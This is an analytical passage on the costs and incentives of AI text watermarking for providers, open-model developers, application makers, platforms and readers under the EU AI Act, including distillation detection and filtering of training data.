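Running a text watermark adds very little overhead for a provider. Anthropic says its mark needs no extra tokens, has a negligible effect on speed and doesn't raise the price. Sander and colleagues put the sampling overhead of TextSeal, Meta's method, at 0.3% or less.

A badly designed mark could still raise a provider's computing costs if it interfered with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. TextSeal uses one of its two keys for the drafted tokens and the other when the large model replaces a rejected one, so providers can keep using speculative decoding.

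A provider can also use its mark to keep its own output out of future training data. Suppose OpenAI collects a million 400-token web pages, of which 50,000 contain only marked ChatGPT text. Half of those are unedited, and people have replaced a quarter of the words in the other half. At textGrain's detection rates of 92% for the unedited pages and 17% for the edited ones, and a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter would remove about 27,000 of the marked pages and 9,500 of the 950,000 unmarked ones. Nearly half of the marked pages would remain. OpenAI couldn't filter out Claude's text this way without access to Anthropic's detector.

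A provider may also be able to use a mark to detect that a rival has trained on its output. Such training, called distillation, lets a company cheaply copy some of an expensive model's abilities. Sander and colleagues report that a "student" model trained on watermarked output inherits a detectable sign of the watermark. Their experiment extends earlier work on this effect to reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Te Lintelo and colleagues saw a similar effect with their mark, which is embedded in the model's weights.

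Even a weak trace could be useful, because the provider can generate as much text as it likes from the suspected model. In Aaronson's scheme, which TextSeal builds on, each token of unmarked text scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the suspected model's tokens average 1.01. In a 1,000-token answer, the trace would add 10 points, well within the chance variation of about 32. Over a million tokens, it would add 10,000 points, ten times the chance variation of about 1,000. The provider would have to count repeated phrases only once, because otherwise a few habits of style could distort the result.

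Such a result would be strong evidence that the student had learned from marked text, but it wouldn't show how the text got into the training data. People post a lot of Claude's writing online, so a rival could have collected it by accident. A provider could get better evidence by using a separate key to mark the text it sends to a suspected customer. But Anthropic would have trouble doing this while promising that nobody can trace its mark to an organisation.

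Marking can also damage a provider's reputation. If a fraudster uses Claude to write a fake letter from a bank, the watermark could link the letter to Anthropic, while a competitor that doesn't mark its output would be harder to identify. Forgers could also imitate the watermark to link Anthropic to text that Claude never wrote.

### Developers of open models

The developer of an open-weight model has less reason to add a mark. It usually earns nothing when others run the model, and to make marking work it would have to withhold the unmarked original, which many companies and researchers would prefer to build on.

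A mark that spreads through distillation could help a developer show that someone had broken its licence. But a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 allows almost any use, so a developer that chose one would have little to enforce. The mark is more valuable to a developer that restricts commercial use or sells a licence to large companies.

Other companies' marks can also harm open-weight developers. If a small laboratory trains its model on text from a closed model without permission, a watermark in that text may expose the laboratory. Even with permission, the new model's output might carry a trace of the other company's mark, and readers could attribute the text to the wrong provider.

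Volunteers who distribute complete AI systems may also face legal duties. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* identifies Article 50 as the part of the Act most relevant to contributors to the foundation's open-source projects. A volunteer project is unlikely to have a lawyer or the staff to run a detection service.

Larger companies have made marking easier. Google released versions of its text watermark for Hugging Face's software, according to InfoQ (2026), and Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to make its technology open source too. A volunteer project can therefore add a tested watermark during decoding instead of inventing its own.

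### Application makers and their customers

A company that builds a writing assistant on Claude gets a text mark without writing any code, but it can't sell customers a version without one. A company that builds on an OpenAI model can choose whether to mark its text, but OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance states that customers are responsible for meeting their own legal obligations. If the company has users in both Europe and the United States, it must either mark everyone's text or build a system that marks only European users' text.

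A watermark can also reveal who supplied an application's model. If a company advertises a writing assistant as its own technology, someone with access to the right detector could find Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermark in the assistant's text. This matters little to a company that discloses its supplier.

DesignRush reports that after the August announcement, people who use Claude for editing or coding worried that the mark would reveal AI involvement in their professional work. Advertising agencies have particular reason to worry because more of their client contracts now require them to disclose AI use. An agency that sells AI-written copy as "in-house creative" work could face a claim based on a detector's result, while one that already discloses AI use has much less to lose.

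Even if a suspicious client got access to Anthropic's detector, a positive result would settle little unless the contract defined what counts as AI use.

DesignRush expects agencies to keep using Claude but to be more selective about where they use it. A copywriter could use it to plan an article and then write the text without it. The article would have no watermark, even if Claude had supplied the whole argument. An agency could also choose a different workflow for confidential projects.

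Some customers will pay to avoid a mark. Subscribers to ByteDance's Dreamina, for example, get unlabelled pictures. But an invisible text watermark doesn't spoil the product the way a visible label can, so customers who object to it are more likely to be worried about detection, privacy or quality.

An application maker can lose business over complaints about quality even when the complaints are wrong. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* describes the loss of precise wording as the basic criticism of text watermarks. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject this claim, but an application maker may still have to explain that to customers who have heard only the complaint.

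Some deployers hope openness about AI will win them business. In August 2026 Dentsu announced that it was the first global advertising group to sign the EU's Code, and linked the decision to trust and growth. Signing could plausibly help, since a large advertising group wins work partly on its reputation, but a press release can't show whether clients prefer an agency that signed.

### Platforms

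Whether labels help a platform's business depends partly on who pays the platform. Substack earns money when readers subscribe to writers, and readers may cancel if they discover that AI wrote the newsletter they pay for. Substack gave readers access to Pangram's AI detector, though no regulator required it to. Its chief executive, Chris Best, uses the word "Claudefishing" for the gap between what readers assume about a text's author and what they get.

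Substack could also publicise a favourable figure. According to DesignRush, Pangram found that 21.9% of Substack's posts were AI-generated or AI-assisted, the lowest rate of any long-form platform it measured. Pangram sells detection, so it benefits when platforms worry about AI text, but Substack has an interest in reassuring subscribers whatever the exact number.

A platform funded by advertising earns money from attention, whether the content is real or AI-generated. The company running it may worry that a label will make people scroll past. The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that this worry is exaggerated for a plain "AI-generated" notice, which gives the company a commercial reason to prefer that wording to a stronger warning.

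Too much synthetic content can also drive users away, so even advertising-funded platforms have a reason to act. Axios reports that LinkedIn and Snap were among the platforms that stepped up their own measures in the summer of 2026.

Guessing which posts are AI-generated takes much more work than reading marks. In the earlier example based on Rednote, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flagged about 81,000 human posts a day. If one author in ten appealed and each appeal took five minutes, reviewers would spend 675 hours a day, or about 84 eight-hour shifts. Software can check a signed record without human reviewers.

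Preserving a mark takes a platform little work, but it mostly benefits the other platforms where people repost the content. Since Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require it, a social network in Europe has little reason to change its upload software. In India, platforms risk losing their legal immunity if they fail to label AI-generated content, so they have an incentive to label too much.

### Users and readers

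People who write with AI gain little from a mark on their text, because they can explain their use of AI better in a sentence of their own. For those who don't want to disclose it, the mark invites questions, even if AI only reworked their own draft.

After OpenAI's announcement, the blogger Reece (2026) called the marking effort "largely misguided" and hoped it wouldn't expand beyond the EU. Users in the EU can't avoid the marking duty by switching between large providers, but users elsewhere can still choose ChatGPT with its default settings.

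Readers gain more, but only if somebody checks the text for a mark. A teacher may learn that a student pasted in an essay unchanged, and an editor may discover that a freelance writer used Claude. Someone reading the same text on a social network usually learns nothing from the mark. Readers therefore can't easily reward a provider for marking its text, even though most people in OpenAI's survey liked the idea of detection.

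### What companies did before the law required it

About 190 organisations had signed the EU's Code by the end of July 2026. Information Age names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories. But DesignRush points out that most signatories chose the part for deployers, which covers visible labels. Far fewer than 190 therefore promised to put hidden marks in their output.

Google had less to lose from the Code than most providers. It had already marked Gemini's text for two years, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use its SynthID technology, so a shared duty to mark content brought rivals closer to what Google was already doing.

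Article 50 binds providers whether or not they sign the Code, so signing is also weak evidence of what companies would do without a law, and their earlier behaviour is more informative.

| Task | What companies did without a specific duty | Would they probably do it without a law? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI images | OpenAI signed images from 2024, but most image tools built on other companies' models had no machine-readable mark | Large providers would; many application makers wouldn't |
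| Watermark text | Google did from 2024, while OpenAI held back a working tool | Some providers would |
| Build marks into open weights | Researchers published methods and some marked copies | Rarely |
| Preserve marks during upload | All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test stripped the marker | Rarely |
| Label images and video | Platforms labelled a third of Indicator's posts in October 2025, and most did better by March 2026 | In part, especially under public pressure |
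| Offer everyone an easy text check | No major provider did | Probably not |

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so companies that began marking that year may already have been preparing for it. The third column may therefore somewhat overstate voluntary marking.

Image marking probably fared better than text marking because an image mark is easier to check and customers have less reason to fear it. OpenAI built a public tool for images before the European duty took effect, but it still restricts its text detector. Anthropic disclosed its text mark in a help-centre update instead of a product launch, which Barnes & Thornburg take as a sign that the company sees the mark as compliance, not a new feature. OpenAI's history is stronger evidence that the law prompted text marking. The company had a text watermark ready by about 2023, waited three years, and then made marking the default only in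 the EU.
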